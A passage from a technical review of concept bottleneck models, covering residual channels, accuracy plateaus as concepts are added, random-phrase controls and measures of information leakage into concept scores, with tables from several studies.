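With accuracies of 85% and 83%, SIS is at least 68%, and with both at 99%, it is at least 98%. Dropout could therefore be enough on the digit task if it made the model accurate without its residual, but Debot and Marra compared dropout with their penalty only on CelebA.

The comparison may also underestimate how well dropout works. The dropout model learned to predict with its residual set to zero, but the SIS calculation set the residual to its average. The penalised models had the same learned vector in training and in the SIS calculation.

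Training the concept part first improved SIS only slightly. Debot and Marra based this test on the two-pass training of Res-CBM, Shang and colleagues' model, but they used a neural concept part and a much wider residual. As they describe it, both parts also output values between 0 and 1, so the residual can only add to a score, whereas in Res-CBM it can also subtract from one. The small improvement still makes sense, because training the concept part well doesn't stop the residual from overriding it.

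The best remedy depends on whether the user wants to keep the residual. If they want its extra accuracy and still need to correct concepts, disentanglement looks most suitable. If they want to remove the residual eventually, the SIS penalty and dropout are more direct, because both train the model to predict without it. Debot and Marra did not include disentanglement in their experimental comparison, so there isn't enough evidence to rank all four remedies.

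### Adding a concept when the residual already supplies it

In the digit task, the concept set already contains everything the answer requires, as it would after a successful search for concepts. Models trained only for accuracy still relied on their residuals. Adding concepts round by round therefore may not reduce this reliance, even if the search finds every missing concept.

The order of training can make this worse. Suppose each round continues from the previous model and gives the new concept a starting weight of zero. For a yes-or-no answer, the gradient for that weight has size 1 − p when the concept is present, where p is the probability of the correct answer. If the residual has already raised p to 99%, the gradient is 0.01. If the concept part alone gives a probability of 50%, training it without the residual produces a gradient of 0.5, 50 times larger. A useful concept can therefore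 stay almost unused if it is added to a model whose residual already predicts the answer well.

Training the concept part separately avoids this problem, even though it did little for SIS in Debot and Marra's test. Disentanglement could help earlier, because a search through the residual would be less likely to return concepts the model already has. A strong SIS penalty in the first rounds would be riskier, because with few concepts available the model would lose accuracy that later concepts might have preserved. These are predictions from how the methods work, since the experiments on them used fixed concept sets.

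With a linear predictor, some rounds may also need to add combinations of existing concepts. In the XOR example, "both present" adds no information beyond c₁ and c₂, so a search for new information only would reject it. But adding it as a named concept would let the linear layer predict every case correctly without a residual.

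## Where do the gains from added concepts level off?

In recent experiments on image datasets, accuracy usually levels off between 30 and 170 concepts, often within two points of a black-box model. But it levels off in much the same way when random dictionary phrases replace the concepts. This plateau is therefore weak evidence that a search has found the right concepts, and researchers need a random control to see how much the named concepts contribute.

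### Two recent curves

AnyBottle adds one concept per round, choosing the one that best accounts for the current error. After the last round, Stammer and colleagues retrain the classifier to work with any number of these concepts. Each training step uses a random number of them, taken in order of discovery. A single model can then be used to plot accuracy against the number of concepts.

Most of the gains come early. On Imagenette (10 easily distinguished classes), Dogs-10 (10 breeds) and Mixed-20 (animals and machines), 27 concepts or fewer gave 90% of the model's final accuracy, and a handful more gave 98%. On Imagenette, a concept for toothed chains added in round 11 helped the model recognize chainsaws, and one for small spheres added in round 15 helped it recognize golf balls. Later rounds made smaller differences. But ISIC-7, which has seven kinds of skin lesion, needed 135 concepts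 to reach 90% of the final accuracy and more than twice as many to reach 98%.

The table gives the final number of concepts and the concept model's accuracy minus the black box's, in percentage points. The last two columns show results with concepts picked at random from the same pool.

| Dataset | Concepts chosen | Distance to black box | Concepts picked at random | Distance to black box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
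| Imagenette | 34 | +0.3 | 185 | +0.2 |
| Dogs-10 | 37 | −1.8 | 129 | −1.4 |
| Mixed-20 | 76 | −0.3 | 150 | −0.9 |
| Machines-15 | 110 | +0.3 | 265 | +0.4 |
| Flowers-102 | 166 | +1.1 | 231 | +1.0 |
| ISIC-7 | 447 | −2.2 | 428 | −11.7 |

On the first five datasets, accuracy leveled off with fewer concepts when they were carefully selected than when they were picked at random, but the final accuracy was about the same. Careful selection made a large difference to the final accuracy only on ISIC-7.

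The black box here is a small neural network that takes the average embedding of all the image's patches as input. A concept score is a pattern's strongest activation across the patches, so it can capture details that are lost in the average. This may be why the concept model overtook the black box on Flowers-102.

Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Matryoshka Concept Bottleneck Models*, put all the concepts in order before training. The first concept is the one that reveals most about the answer y. Each later choice is the concept c with the highest value of

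I(c; y) − average of I(c; s) over the concepts s already chosen

The first term rewards relevance, and the second penalises overlap. If "red breast" is already on the list, "red chest" scores low, and a concept for beak shape may come next. A single network then learns to recognise all the concepts, and separate linear classifiers use the first 8, the first 16 and so on. The table gives each classifier's accuracy in percent.

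| Concepts used | CUB | LAD | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 8 | 40.9 | 7.8 | 79.4 |
| First 16 | 63.2 | 14.6 | 79.5 |
| First 32 | 71.8 | 35.4 | 79.5 |
| First 64 | 73.2 | 67.3 | – |
| First 128 | – | 94.6 | – |
| All | 73.2 (112) | 97.9 (256) | 79.6 (40) |

On CUB, accuracy barely rose after 32 concepts, and the last 48 added nothing. A version that learned to recognise the concepts independently of the bird task had already reached 72.1% accuracy with 16, so the point where gains level off also depends on how the model is trained. On LAD, accuracy was still rising when all the available concepts had been added.

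The curve for CelebA is probably flat for a different reason, which is that the concepts include the label being predicted. The task is to predict "attractive" from the other attributes, but CelebA has only 40 attributes, so a set of 40 concepts would have to include "attractive" itself. The ordering would put it first, which would also explain why correcting just three concepts made the model almost perfect.

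Chen and colleagues compare their CUB result with those of other concept bottleneck models, the best of which reached 74.1%. *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* (De Santis, Tong and colleagues, 2026) reports 76.7% for a black-box network without a bottleneck. This is 3.5 points above the plateau, but the comparison is rough because the two studies used different networks.

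Adding the concepts in random order lowered the F1 score on CUB when there were few concepts, but made no real difference once all 112 were included. With eight concepts, the score was about 3% in random order and 34% in the chosen order.

### The ceiling, and why names don't affect it

For concept scores that are linear in the embedding, the linear probe sets the ceiling. Let the embedding z have d dimensions, and let W contain d concept vectors, none of which is a linear combination of the others. W then has an inverse, so any linear classifier B on the embedding can be rewritten as

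Bz = (BW⁻¹)(Wz)

The right-hand side is a linear classifier on the concept scores Wz with weights BW⁻¹. It makes exactly the same predictions as the probe.

This argument holds regardless of what the concepts mean. If the embedding has 1,024 dimensions, 1,024 random words would do as well as 1,024 carefully chosen concepts, provided their vectors are linearly independent. A search that keeps adding concepts will therefore approach the probe's accuracy even if every concept is irrelevant to the task.

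If K is smaller than the dimension d, K random concept vectors capture on average only K/d of the squared length of a fixed vector, such as one class's weights in the probe. Suppose the fixed vector has length 1. Its squared components along d randomly oriented perpendicular directions add up to 1. No direction is special, so each component contributes 1/d on average, and K of them contribute K/d. The same holds for K random vectors that aren't perpendicular, because they span a randomly oriented space with K dimensions.

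Res-CBM finished with 247 concepts on CIFAR-10, in an embedding with 1,024 dimensions. That many random directions would capture 247/1,024 of the vector's squared length on average, or about 24%. Srivastava, Yan and Weng (2024), in *VLG-CBM*, prove a related bound on the error in the classifier's output. If w is the weight vector to be approximated and λ is the variance of the embeddings along the direction in which they vary most, the average squared error is at most

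λ (1 − K/d) ‖w‖²

for K below d, and zero from K = d onwards. With 247 random directions, the bound is still 76% of its starting value.

Real embeddings are much easier to capture than this suggests, because images vary a lot along some directions and hardly at all along others. An error in w matters only along directions in which the images differ. If all the variation lay in 200 of the 1,024 dimensions, 247 random vectors would lose nothing, although they would still capture only 24% of an arbitrary vector. Errors in a classifier's scores also don't reduce its accuracy as long as the correct class still scores highest. However, word embeddings tend to point in similar directions, so K random words usually cover less of the space than K random vectors.

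### Random words on the same curve

In *Concept Flow Models*, Wang and Paschke (2026) measured how accurately CIFAR-10 images can be classified using random dictionary phrases as concepts. They used a 512-dimensional version of CLIP. The linear probe was 94.6% accurate.

| Random phrases | K/d | Accuracy | Points below the probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1.6% | 63.5% | 31.1 |
| 16 | 3.1% | 72.0% | 22.6 |
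| 32 | 6.3% | 84.0% | 10.6 |
| 64 | 12.5% | 89.8% | 4.8 |
| 128 | 25% | 91.3% | 3.3 |
| 256 | 50% | 92.3% | 2.3 |
| 512 | 100% | 92.6% | 2.0 |

This looks like a successful search for concepts, because accuracy rises steeply up to about 64 phrases and then slowly approaches that of the black box. With 64 phrases, which cover an eighth of the dimensions, the classifier comes within five points of the probe. With 512, it could in principle match the probe exactly. It fell short, probably because many of the phrases had nearly parallel vectors, as in the set of 1,058 ConceptNet concepts.

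Wang and Paschke also compared random phrases with an equal number of concepts that LaBo gets from a language model. UCF-101 consists of video frames of human actions, and TinyImageNet has small pictures in 200 classes.

| Dataset | Number of concepts | Random phrases | LaBo's concepts | Difference | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 60 | 89.2 | 90.9 | 1.7 | 94.6 |
| CIFAR-100 | 200 | 68.5 | 71.0 | 2.5 | 77.5 |
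| TinyImageNet | 400 | 68.8 | 69.9 | 1.1 | 75.3 |
| UCF-101 | 202 | 79.2 | 84.6 | 5.5 | 95.0 |
| CUB | 400 | 52.2 | 65.1 | 12.9 | 71.7 |

Meaningful concepts outperformed random phrases by at most 2.5 points on the three datasets of everyday things. The gap was much larger on birds, presumably because bird species differ along directions in which CLIP embeddings vary little, and random phrases rarely capture those directions.

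Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026) went further in *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*, using terms from Roman law and random strings of letters as concepts. Each set gave more than 85% accuracy on 100 ImageNet classes, compared with 91.3% for the linear probe. There were 2,500 random strings, more than the 2,048 dimensions of the network's embedding, so we would expect their result from the rank argument.

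To fix this, Tapli and colleagues compute the concept scores with a small neural network instead of a linear layer, so that the two steps no longer collapse into one linear classifier. Using irrelevant concepts then lowers accuracy by about 25 points. The choice of concepts now matters, but this doesn't guarantee that the scores measure the concepts they are named after, since a neural network can also encode class information in them. Tapli and colleagues say that their final models still need tests for leakage.

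### Limiting the concepts behind each prediction

Srivastava and colleagues limit how many concepts the classifier may use for each class. Their measure, the number of effective concepts (NEC), is the average number of nonzero weights per class. At an NEC of 5, a user can read every concept behind an answer, and the classifier can no longer combine hundreds of random scores into a copy of the probe.

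With CLIP embeddings, real concepts gave higher accuracy than random ones once NEC was limited. At an NEC of 5, a concept layer with random weights was 67.6% accurate on CIFAR-10 and 25.4% on CUB, while VLG-CBM, the model proposed in the same paper, reached 88.6% and 60.4%. VLG-CBM gets its concepts from a language model and uses an object detector to find them in the training images.

Limiting NEC worked less well with a network already trained to recognise bird species. At an NEC of 5, random concepts reached 68.9% accuracy on CUB, compared with 75.8% for VLG-CBM and 53.5% for Label-free CBM. The network's embeddings already separate the species, so a few of the 512 random directions probably help identify each one.

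De Santis, Tong and colleagues found a second problem, in how VLG-CBM labels concepts. The detector looks for a concept only in images of the classes for which the language model proposed it. If the concept was proposed for a single species, the detector can mark it present only in photographs of that species, so learning to detect the concept is almost the same as learning to detect the species. When they replaced the concepts with random words, VLG-CBM came close to black-box accuracy on CUB with only about 1.5 concepts per prediction. When they changed the labelling so that the detector checked every image for every concept, accuracy dropped for both random and real concepts.

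M-CBM takes its concepts from patterns in the black-box network and has a language model name them and label example images. The number of concepts per prediction is the number needed to cover 95% of the total absolute contribution to a class's score, averaged over classes and images. With five concepts, M-CBM was 3.0 points below the black box on CUB and 4.0 points below it on ImageNet, and on CUB it did better than random words. From about 10 concepts upwards, random words did about as well. For this model, adding concepts is useful up to around 10 per prediction, although accuracy continues to rise slightly after that.

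### The control a discovery experiment needs

A round-by-round study should plot a second curve, from a copy of the model that receives meaningless concepts. The copy should receive the same number of concepts as the original and be treated the same way in every other respect. If the method picks the best of 8,192 candidates, the copy should use the best of 8,192 meaningless ones. If the method adjusts concept vectors during training, the copy's vectors should be adjusted too. Random words should go through the same labelling as real concepts, and both models should have the same limit on concepts per prediction.

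AnyBottle's random picks come from the same pool of real patterns, so as a control they test how well the method selects concepts but not whether the concepts' meaning matters.

*Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) describes an equivalent test for concepts with human labels. The test shuffles the concept labels among the training images, retrains the model and measures the remaining accuracy. The shuffled labels no longer describe the images, so accuracy well above chance must come from information other than the concepts' meaning.

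The difference between the two copies' accuracy curves shows how much the real concepts add in each round. If the curves coincide, the real concepts may still be correct and useful to a reader, but the rise in accuracy isn't evidence that they are.

### Why a curve can flatten too early

A curve can also flatten well below the ceiling. There are four likely causes, which need different remedies.

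| Cause | What would point to it |
|---|---|
| The vocabulary lacks fine distinctions | A classifier given the true concept values also stalls, and the classes it confuses share the same values |
| The model detects its concepts poorly | The true values give much higher accuracy than the model's own scores |
| The new concepts are redundant | The existing scores already predict each new score, but an unnamed trained vector would still raise accuracy |
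| There are too few training examples | Accuracy keeps rising on the training images but not on new ones, and more images raise the plateau |

Where concept labels exist, the most informative test is to train the same classifier once on the true labels and once on the predicted scores. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) makes this comparison to look for leakage, which shows up when the classifier trained on predicted scores performs better. If the one trained on true labels performs much better, the problem is concept detection. If both perform badly, the vocabulary is probably too small.

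Chen and colleagues' results allow a similar comparison for CUB. With the first 32 concepts, the model was 71.8% accurate using its own concept scores and 98.5% accurate after they replaced those scores with the correct values. These concepts were therefore almost sufficient to identify the species, and the main limit was detecting them correctly. The network recognised them with 93.8% accuracy, or about two wrong scores per photograph. The remaining 80 concepts added little new information about the species. They could still have compensated for detection errors, but they raised accuracy by only 1.4 points.

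The ordering rule of Chen and colleagues reduces redundancy but may not eliminate it. The rule compares concepts in pairs, so it can fail to detect that a concept follows from several others together. It can also undervalue a concept that is useful only in combination with another, as in the XOR example.

AnyBottle has no human concept labels, but its results on ISIC-7 suggest that its vocabulary was too limited. It scored 12.4 points below the black box when it used patterns learned from general images. After Stammer and colleagues tuned the pool of patterns to skin lesions, the gap shrank to 2.2 points. However, the tuning also trained the patterns to preserve the black box's outputs, so some of the improvement may come from patterns that encode the diagnosis without matching anything a doctor could describe. A limited vocabulary may also explain Res-CBM's weak result on birds.

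On Dogs-10, the search probably stopped too soon because the validation set, which determines when to stop, had too few images. With 37 concepts, the model matched the black box on the validation images but was still 1.8 points behind on the test images, or about nine photographs out of 500. A version with yes-or-no concept scores kept 89 concepts and finished 0.3 points ahead of the black box, so the pool still contained useful patterns when the first search ended.

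The diagnosis for CUB depends on which labels count as true. Chen and colleagues, like most researchers, use labels that are identical for every photograph of a species. Correcting a score to such a label can give the model a clue to the species that isn't in the photograph, such as that the bird has grey legs when its legs are hidden. Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, found that the species labels agree with the original labels for individual photographs in only about 82% of cases. The best classifier they trained on the true labels for each photograph identified just 37.5% of the birds correctly.

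By that standard, the concepts contain far too little information, and a model with 73% accuracy must get much of its information from elsewhere. The original labels are noisy because one person labelled each photograph, so 37.5% is not a strict limit. But when Saralajew and colleagues restricted each concept score to depend only on a small patch of the image, the accuracy of a classifier using those scores fell from 72% to 43%, which supports the same conclusion. The plateau on CUB therefore seems to result from poor concept detection if we use the species labels, but from missing concepts if we use the labels for individual photographs.

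## Does a small residual mean that the model has been explained?

If a model's labels rarely change when its residual is switched off, its concept scores account for most of those labels. The scores may still not account for the model's confidence, and they may carry information beyond the concepts they are named after. In one experiment, a model with no residual recognised every concept correctly and was 99.9% accurate, but a version trained to keep all other information out of its scores was only 24.9% accurate.

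### What the residual does bound

Suppose that switching the residual off changes the model's label on 10% of inputs. An explanation that computes each label from the concept scores alone, using the model's own weights, will then give a different label from the model on exactly those inputs.

A separate rule that imitates the model's labels from its concept scores may do better. On the digit task, a table of sums reproduces the labels of an accurate model even if the model takes the sum from its residual. But if a model is 90% accurate and its concepts allow at most 86%, no concept-only rule can agree with it on more than 96% of inputs, because the rule would then be more than 86% accurate itself. The two quantities therefore enclose the error of the best concept-only rule:

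residual gain ≤ share of labels the best rule gets wrong ≤ 1 − SIS

With a gain of 4 points and an SIS of 90%, that share is between 4% and 10%.

These limits apply to the model's labels, not to its confidence. For example, if a clinic takes a biopsy when the model puts the probability of cancer above 90%, a residual that raises the probability from 60% to 95% leads to a biopsy, even though the label stays the same.

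The way a model combines concepts to predict a label can also be hard to understand. Debot and Marra distinguish representation interpretability, which requires a prediction to use only quantities with a human meaning, from functional interpretability, which requires a readable rule for combining them. A large neural network that receives only concepts has representation interpretability but not functional interpretability. SIS measures only representation interpretability, and it assumes that something else has already prevented leakage. Any model without a residual has an SIS of 100%, however much its concept scores leak.

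### How information moves into the concept scores

Suppose two bird species both have grey legs, and a model gives "grey legs" a score of 0.97 for one and 0.88 for the other. Both scores are correct, since both mean "present". But a linear layer with a weight of 100 on this concept turns the 0.09 difference into nine points, which is enough to separate the species, while a user sees only that the bird has grey legs.

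Training produces such differences whenever it can adjust the scores to reduce errors in the final answer. Retraining a model without its residual, as CT-CBM does, pushes the scores to encode the information the residual carried. Fixed concept vectors on a frozen embedding can't adapt this way, but a large set of them can still encode the embedding, as the random-word controls showed.

*Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that recommends cancer treatment from biopsy images, using concepts such as tumour grade. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which none of the concepts covers, so the model may learn to encode signs of spread in the score for grade. A doctor's correction to the grade would then change the recommendation for reasons unrelated to grade.

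They measure leakage by comparing each score ĉᵢ with the true concept cᵢ. The concepts-task leakage is

CTLᵢ = max(0, [I(ĉᵢ; y) − I(cᵢ; y)] / H(y))

where y is the label and H(y) its entropy. If the label has 1 bit of entropy, the true concept reveals 0.2 bits of it and the score reveals 0.5, the leakage is 0.3. A companion measure, interconcept leakage, does the same for pairs of concepts:

ICLᵢⱼ = max(0, I(ĉᵢ; ĉⱼ) / √(H(ĉᵢ)H(ĉⱼ)) − I(cᵢ; cⱼ) / √(H(cᵢ)H(cⱼ)))

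It is positive when two scores predict each other better than the true concepts do.

Accuracy can miss leakage entirely. Parisini and colleagues trained two models on pictures of 3D shapes, and both were 100% accurate on the concepts and on the task. Replacing the concept scores with the correct values did not lower one model's task accuracy, but it left the other 67 points below a predictor trained on the true concepts. That model's scores were already all on the right side of 0.5, so the replacement corrected no mistakes and only erased the extra information in the scores. Across eight datasets or versions of datasets, the correlation between CTL and this kind of accuracy loss ranged from 0.49 to 0.84.

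They also removed concepts from five datasets and trained models with three strengths of concept supervision (the weight that training gives to matching the concept labels). Leakage was higher with the incomplete set in 14 of the 15 comparisons. When supervision was weak, accuracy stayed about as high as with the complete set, even though the true values of the remaining concepts allowed only 65.5% accuracy on the 3D shapes. Stronger supervision reduced leakage but did not eliminate it. Using a linear predictor on a task that needed a nonlinear one also increased leakage in seven of nine comparisons.

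Adding missing concepts should therefore reduce both leakage and residual gain. A search that stops early and deletes the residual may instead increase leakage, and SIS would not show the increase.

CTL can miss leakage too. Recognition errors reduce the information a score carries about the label, so they can offset leakage in the same score. Two scores together can also carry information about the label that neither carries alone. CTL also requires true concept labels, which discovered concepts usually lack. *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025) tests measures of this kind on artificial data in which the researchers control how much the label depends on information beyond the concepts.

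Rounding every score to yes or no removes the fine differences, but recognition errors can still reveal the class. If a detector wrongly detects grey legs on every vireo, a predictor trained on its outputs can learn to use that error to identify vireos. Parisini and colleagues avoid this in the models they use as a leak-free reference by training the predictor on true concept values.

### Was there ever a bottleneck?

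*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega, 2025) argues that leakage follows from how these models' training objective is defined. The objective requires each concept to be predictable from its own part of the representation, but it doesn't require that part to contain only the concept. In principle, that part could encode the whole image and still meet the requirement.

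Their remedy adds a penalty that pulls the score for a yes-or-no concept, before its conversion to a probability, towards +3 if the concept is present and −3 if it is absent. Two species with grey legs then have the same target score for that concept. Training also adds random noise to the scores, which masks small differences between them.

To test for leakage, Almudévar and colleagues withheld some known properties of the images from the concept set. They trained one classifier to predict a withheld property from the true concepts and another to predict it from the true concepts plus the model's scores. The improvement, as a share of the property's entropy, measures how much information about the property the scores add to the true concepts. All figures in the table are percentages.

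| Dataset | Withheld information in scores, ordinary model | With strong penalty | Accuracy, ordinary model | With strong penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPI3D (simple objects) | 28.1 | 0.0 | 99.9 | 24.9 |
| Shapes3D | 18.1 | 0.0 | 100.0 | 30.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 18.5 | 17.6 | 73.8 | 70.5 |
| CUB | 3.8 | 2.4 | 77.6 | 73.5 |
| AwA2 | 1.4 | 0.7 | 91.1 | 88.7 |

The first two datasets were designed as extreme cases, in which the task was to name an object's shape from concepts that reveal little about it. All the models recognised these concepts perfectly, so most of the ordinary models' accuracy came from leakage. On the photographs, the strong penalty lowered accuracy by two to four points.

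With a weak penalty, the Shapes3D model was still 100% accurate when its scores contained only 2.5% of the withheld information, so the low figures for CUB and AwA2 are not reassuring by themselves. Those figures are probably low partly because the remaining concepts nearly determine the withheld ones, which leaves little for the scores to add.

The penalty also had little effect on CIFAR-10, where it removed about a twentieth of the withheld information. Almudévar and colleagues acknowledge that complete removal is difficult on varied images. For future work, they suggest adding a variable, which would be a residual channel, to hold the useful information the concepts lack so that the concept scores could stay free of it.

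### The case for keeping some leakage

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that leakage should be controlled rather than eliminated. The paper uses "leakage" for both residual channels and extra information in the concept scores. Real concept sets are rarely complete, so a model restricted to pure concepts lacks I(Y; X | C), the information about the answer that the input contains and the concepts don't. Few people would use such a model, because they value accuracy highly. The paper concludes that a useful model needs some path for the missing information.

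The paper calls leakage benign if it meets two conditions. Each concept's representation has to split into a part C̄ᵢ that an intervention changes and a remainder Rᵢ that it does not change. R stands for all the remainders, Ĉ₋ᵢ for the representations of the other concepts, and C₋ᵢ for their true values.

- Sufficiency: I(Y; R | C) ≈ I(Y; X | C). The remainder contains everything useful that the concepts lack.
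- Localisation: I(Y; C̄ᵢ | Rᵢ, Ĉ₋ᵢ) ≈ I(Y; Cᵢ | C₋ᵢ). What a concept contributes to the answer is in the part that an intervention changes.

A remainder that copied "grey legs" would fail the localisation condition, because the concept's own part would add nothing to the copy.

To achieve sufficiency, Espinosa Zarlenga adds an intervention loss like that of Marcou and colleagues, which is the prediction error when all concepts have their correct values. For a predictor flexible enough to use everything it receives, the lowest possible value of this loss is

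H(Y | C) − I(Y; R | C)

The first term doesn't depend on the model, so training can lower the loss only by putting more useful information into the remainder. In the CIFAR-100 example, knowing the correct group leaves 2.32 bits of uncertainty about the class, so a remainder that supplies 2 bits reduces the loss to 0.32 bits. The loss thus encourages the model to fill its residual with useful information that the concepts lack, whereas the SIS penalty discourages any use of the residual.

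Localisation is too hard to optimise directly, but Espinosa Zarlenga suggests that it follows because networks tend to learn simple solutions, and reading a concept where the intervention puts it is simpler than encoding it again elsewhere. One experiment supports this. When an ordinary network was trained on CUB, the extra loss was computed with 22 neurons overwritten by the correct values of 22 concepts. No other part of training used concept labels. Afterwards, correcting those neurons improved the network's predictions, and the neurons' uncorrected values predicted the concepts with an average AUROC of 80.8%, where chance is 50%.

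The main test used a model with the same 22 concepts and 500 unnamed activations. Trained with the extra loss, this model was 73.3% accurate, compared with 47.6% for a bottleneck model whose predictor was trained on true concept values. The two models recognised concepts about equally well, with AUROCs of 93.7% and 93.9%. Correcting concepts improved the larger model too, but barely helped when it was trained without the extra loss.

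Espinosa Zarlenga then compared the five largest weights for each species in the two models. On average, 4.31 of the five were the same, close to the 4.45 for two bottleneck models that differed only in their random starting point. Without the extra loss, the overlap was 2.01. Espinosa Zarlenga asks why the other model shouldn't count as interpretable if the bottleneck model does.

Looking only at the largest weights can understate how much a model relies on its unnamed activations. If each of the 22 concepts had a weight of 1 and each of the 500 unnamed activations a weight of 0.2, the top five would all be concepts, but the unnamed activations would hold 82% of the total weight. The accuracies also suggest that the model depends heavily on these activations. If the 22 concept scores alone allow no more than about 48% accuracy, switching off the unnamed activations must change at least a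 quarter of the predicted labels. The published experiments don't include this test.

Improvement after corrections is also weaker evidence than it appears. Parisini and colleagues studied concept embedding models, which represent each concept by two vectors, one for "present" and one for "absent". A correction selects the vector that matches the truth. On CUB and one artificial dataset, the matching vectors contained more information about the answer than the others did, especially in models trained with corrections. Part of the improvement may therefore come from this extra information rather than from the concept itself. The matching vectors did not show this advantage on three other datasets.

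The result extends beyond the 22-concept test. Espinosa Zarlenga repeated the experiments with all 312 CUB attributes, 143 automatically generated concepts for CIFAR-10, nine concepts for AwA2, and photographs of 717 kinds of scene. The extra loss made models respond well to corrections in all four experiments, provided the corrections left the leaked information in place. On AwA2, models that stored this information in the scores themselves at first lost accuracy when users made corrections, because each correction erased some of it.

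That exception favours a separate residual over leakage in the concept scores, because researchers can switch off a residual and count the labels that change. They can't separately switch off extra information inside a score, and correcting the concept also destroys that information. The paper makes a good case that incomplete models need another source of information, but a much weaker case for putting that information in a score labelled as a concept.

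### Explaining the task or explaining the model

Espinosa Zarlenga also argues that with an incomplete concept set, even models without leakage can't fully explain their predictions. But the 47.6% accurate bird classifier computes each label from 22 concept scores and a table of weights. Given the scores, the weights fully explain its choice of label, even when the label is wrong. The incomplete concept set leaves unexplained how to tell 200 species apart, which is a gap in explaining the task rather than the model.

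Debot and Marra's digit models are the reverse case. Two digits fully determine their sum, but the models trained only for accuracy relied on their residuals, so the digits did not explain how those models predicted the sum.

We therefore learn more about the task from residual gain, and more about the trained model from residual dependence. Someone who wants to learn which features distinguish skin cancers needs a concept set that leaves little residual gain. Someone auditing a particular cancer classifier needs low residual dependence and low leakage, even if the concepts it uses are medically irrelevant. Ghosh and colleagues applied their method to a network that recognised birds by their backgrounds. The concept "forest" belonged in the explanation of that network, although it does not belong in a description of waterbirds.

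The distinction also separates two responses to an incomplete concept set. If no further concepts are available, Parisini and colleagues conclude that the task isn't suited to a concept-based model, while Espinosa Zarlenga would keep the accurate model and accept a partial explanation. A partial explanation may well be enough for a user who can check the answer in other ways, but a doctor who must justify a treatment from the model's stated reasons also needs the model to report which predictions depend on the residual.

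### What the remainder may hold

Researchers disagree about whether the remainder can ever be explained, and the answer depends on what it contains. Debot and Marra call sidechannels "never interpretable", whatever their form, because nobody has aligned them with a human meaning. Ghosh and colleagues assume that a black box has interpretable and uninterpretable components, and leave the uninterpretable ones to their final residual network. Shang and colleagues say their residual vectors have "unclear meanings" and treat them as concepts still to be found. Espinosa Zarlenga does not require the remainder to be named, as long as it is useful and people can still correct the concepts.

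The residual may contain features that people could recognise but haven't named, such as a wing marking missing from the concept list. For such features, the approach of Shang and colleagues is the most promising. A feature can leave the residual once someone names it and checks the name against images, so "never interpretable" is too strong. The phrase is accurate until then, and most of Steerling-8B's discovered concepts are still at that stage. In the method of Ghosh and colleagues, what counts as uninterpretable also depends on the concept list, because a longer list might let an expert cover more examples.

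Combinations of named concepts, like those in the XOR example, need a rule rather than a new word, and a search for the nearest word could return something misleading. The logical rules of Ghosh and colleagues can express such combinations, so an example that needs one doesn't have to stay in the residual. The benign-leakage conditions don't settle this case, because a combination adds no information to the concepts it combines, and the proof for the extra loss assumes a predictor that could form the combination itself.

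Some of the remainder may be noise, such as blurred photographs, wrong labels or details unrelated to the task. Ordinary bottleneck models on Shapes3D retained about a fifth of the information about the viewing angle, which had no bearing on the answer. No concept will predict a random labelling error, so Ghosh and colleagues are right to allow for examples that no interpretable model covers. Some of the images left to their final residual network may be noisy in this way, since the original black box also classified them poorly. Such a remainder needs no explanation for the task, but an auditor may still need to know why the trained model gives the answer it does for a blurred photograph.

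Memorised examples are the hardest case for the idea of benign leakage. A residual that identifies each training photograph can bring the extra loss close to zero without learning anything general. Espinosa Zarlenga faced this risk with the scene photographs, which have only about 20 examples per class, and randomly dropped 75% of the residual's neurons during training to limit it. Concepts derived from such a residual would identify individual photographs, so they could explain the model's answers for those photographs but nothing about scenes. Comparing the residual gain on training and test images can reveal the problem, because memorised answers raise accuracy only on training images.
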